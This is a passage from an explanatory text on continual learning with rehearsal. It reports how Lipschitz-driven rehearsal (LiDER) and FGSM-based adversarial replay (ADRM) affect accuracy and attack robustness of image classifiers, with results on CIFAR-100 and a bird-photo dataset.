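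$$\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

holds for every pair of inputs. Computing it exactly is infeasible, but the product of the layers' own constants gives an upper limit. Three layers that each at most double a difference can together enlarge it at most eightfold. In networks trained with replay, Bonicelli and colleagues found that the constant grew as the buffer shrank, while accuracy under attack fell.

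Their method, Lipschitz-driven rehearsal (LiDER), estimates each layer's Lipschitz constant on the buffered images. It adds one loss term that keeps the estimate near a learned target and another that pulls it towards zero. On clean images, LiDER raised DER++'s accuracy in all eight tests. On CIFAR-100, with 500 buffered images and a network trained from random weights, accuracy rose from 37.1% to 39.3%. On a set of bird photographs, with 400 buffered images and a network pretrained on ImageNet, it rose from 49.3% to 57.9%. The gains suggest that DER++ networks are still too sensitive around their buffered images, even with the penalty on stored outputs. Applying LiDER to the new task's images instead lowered DER++'s accuracy on CIFAR-100 when the network started from random weights.

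ADRM applies FGSM to the replayed images with a random ε between 1/255 and 16/255, and trains on the altered images whether or not they fool the network. Khan and colleagues found that it beat the other methods under three kinds of attack. Too much of this training lowers clean accuracy. With nine training steps, clean accuracy was 74.8% when altered images made up 10% of the replay and 65.4%, below plain ER, when they made up all of it.

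Their comparison also included three methods that match a saved copy of the old network. WA and PODNet (which matches internal features) were among the more resistant to attack, while iCaRL was among the more vulnerable. Matching an old network evidently isn't enough to make a model adversarially robust, which makes sense if the old network was just as easy to attack.
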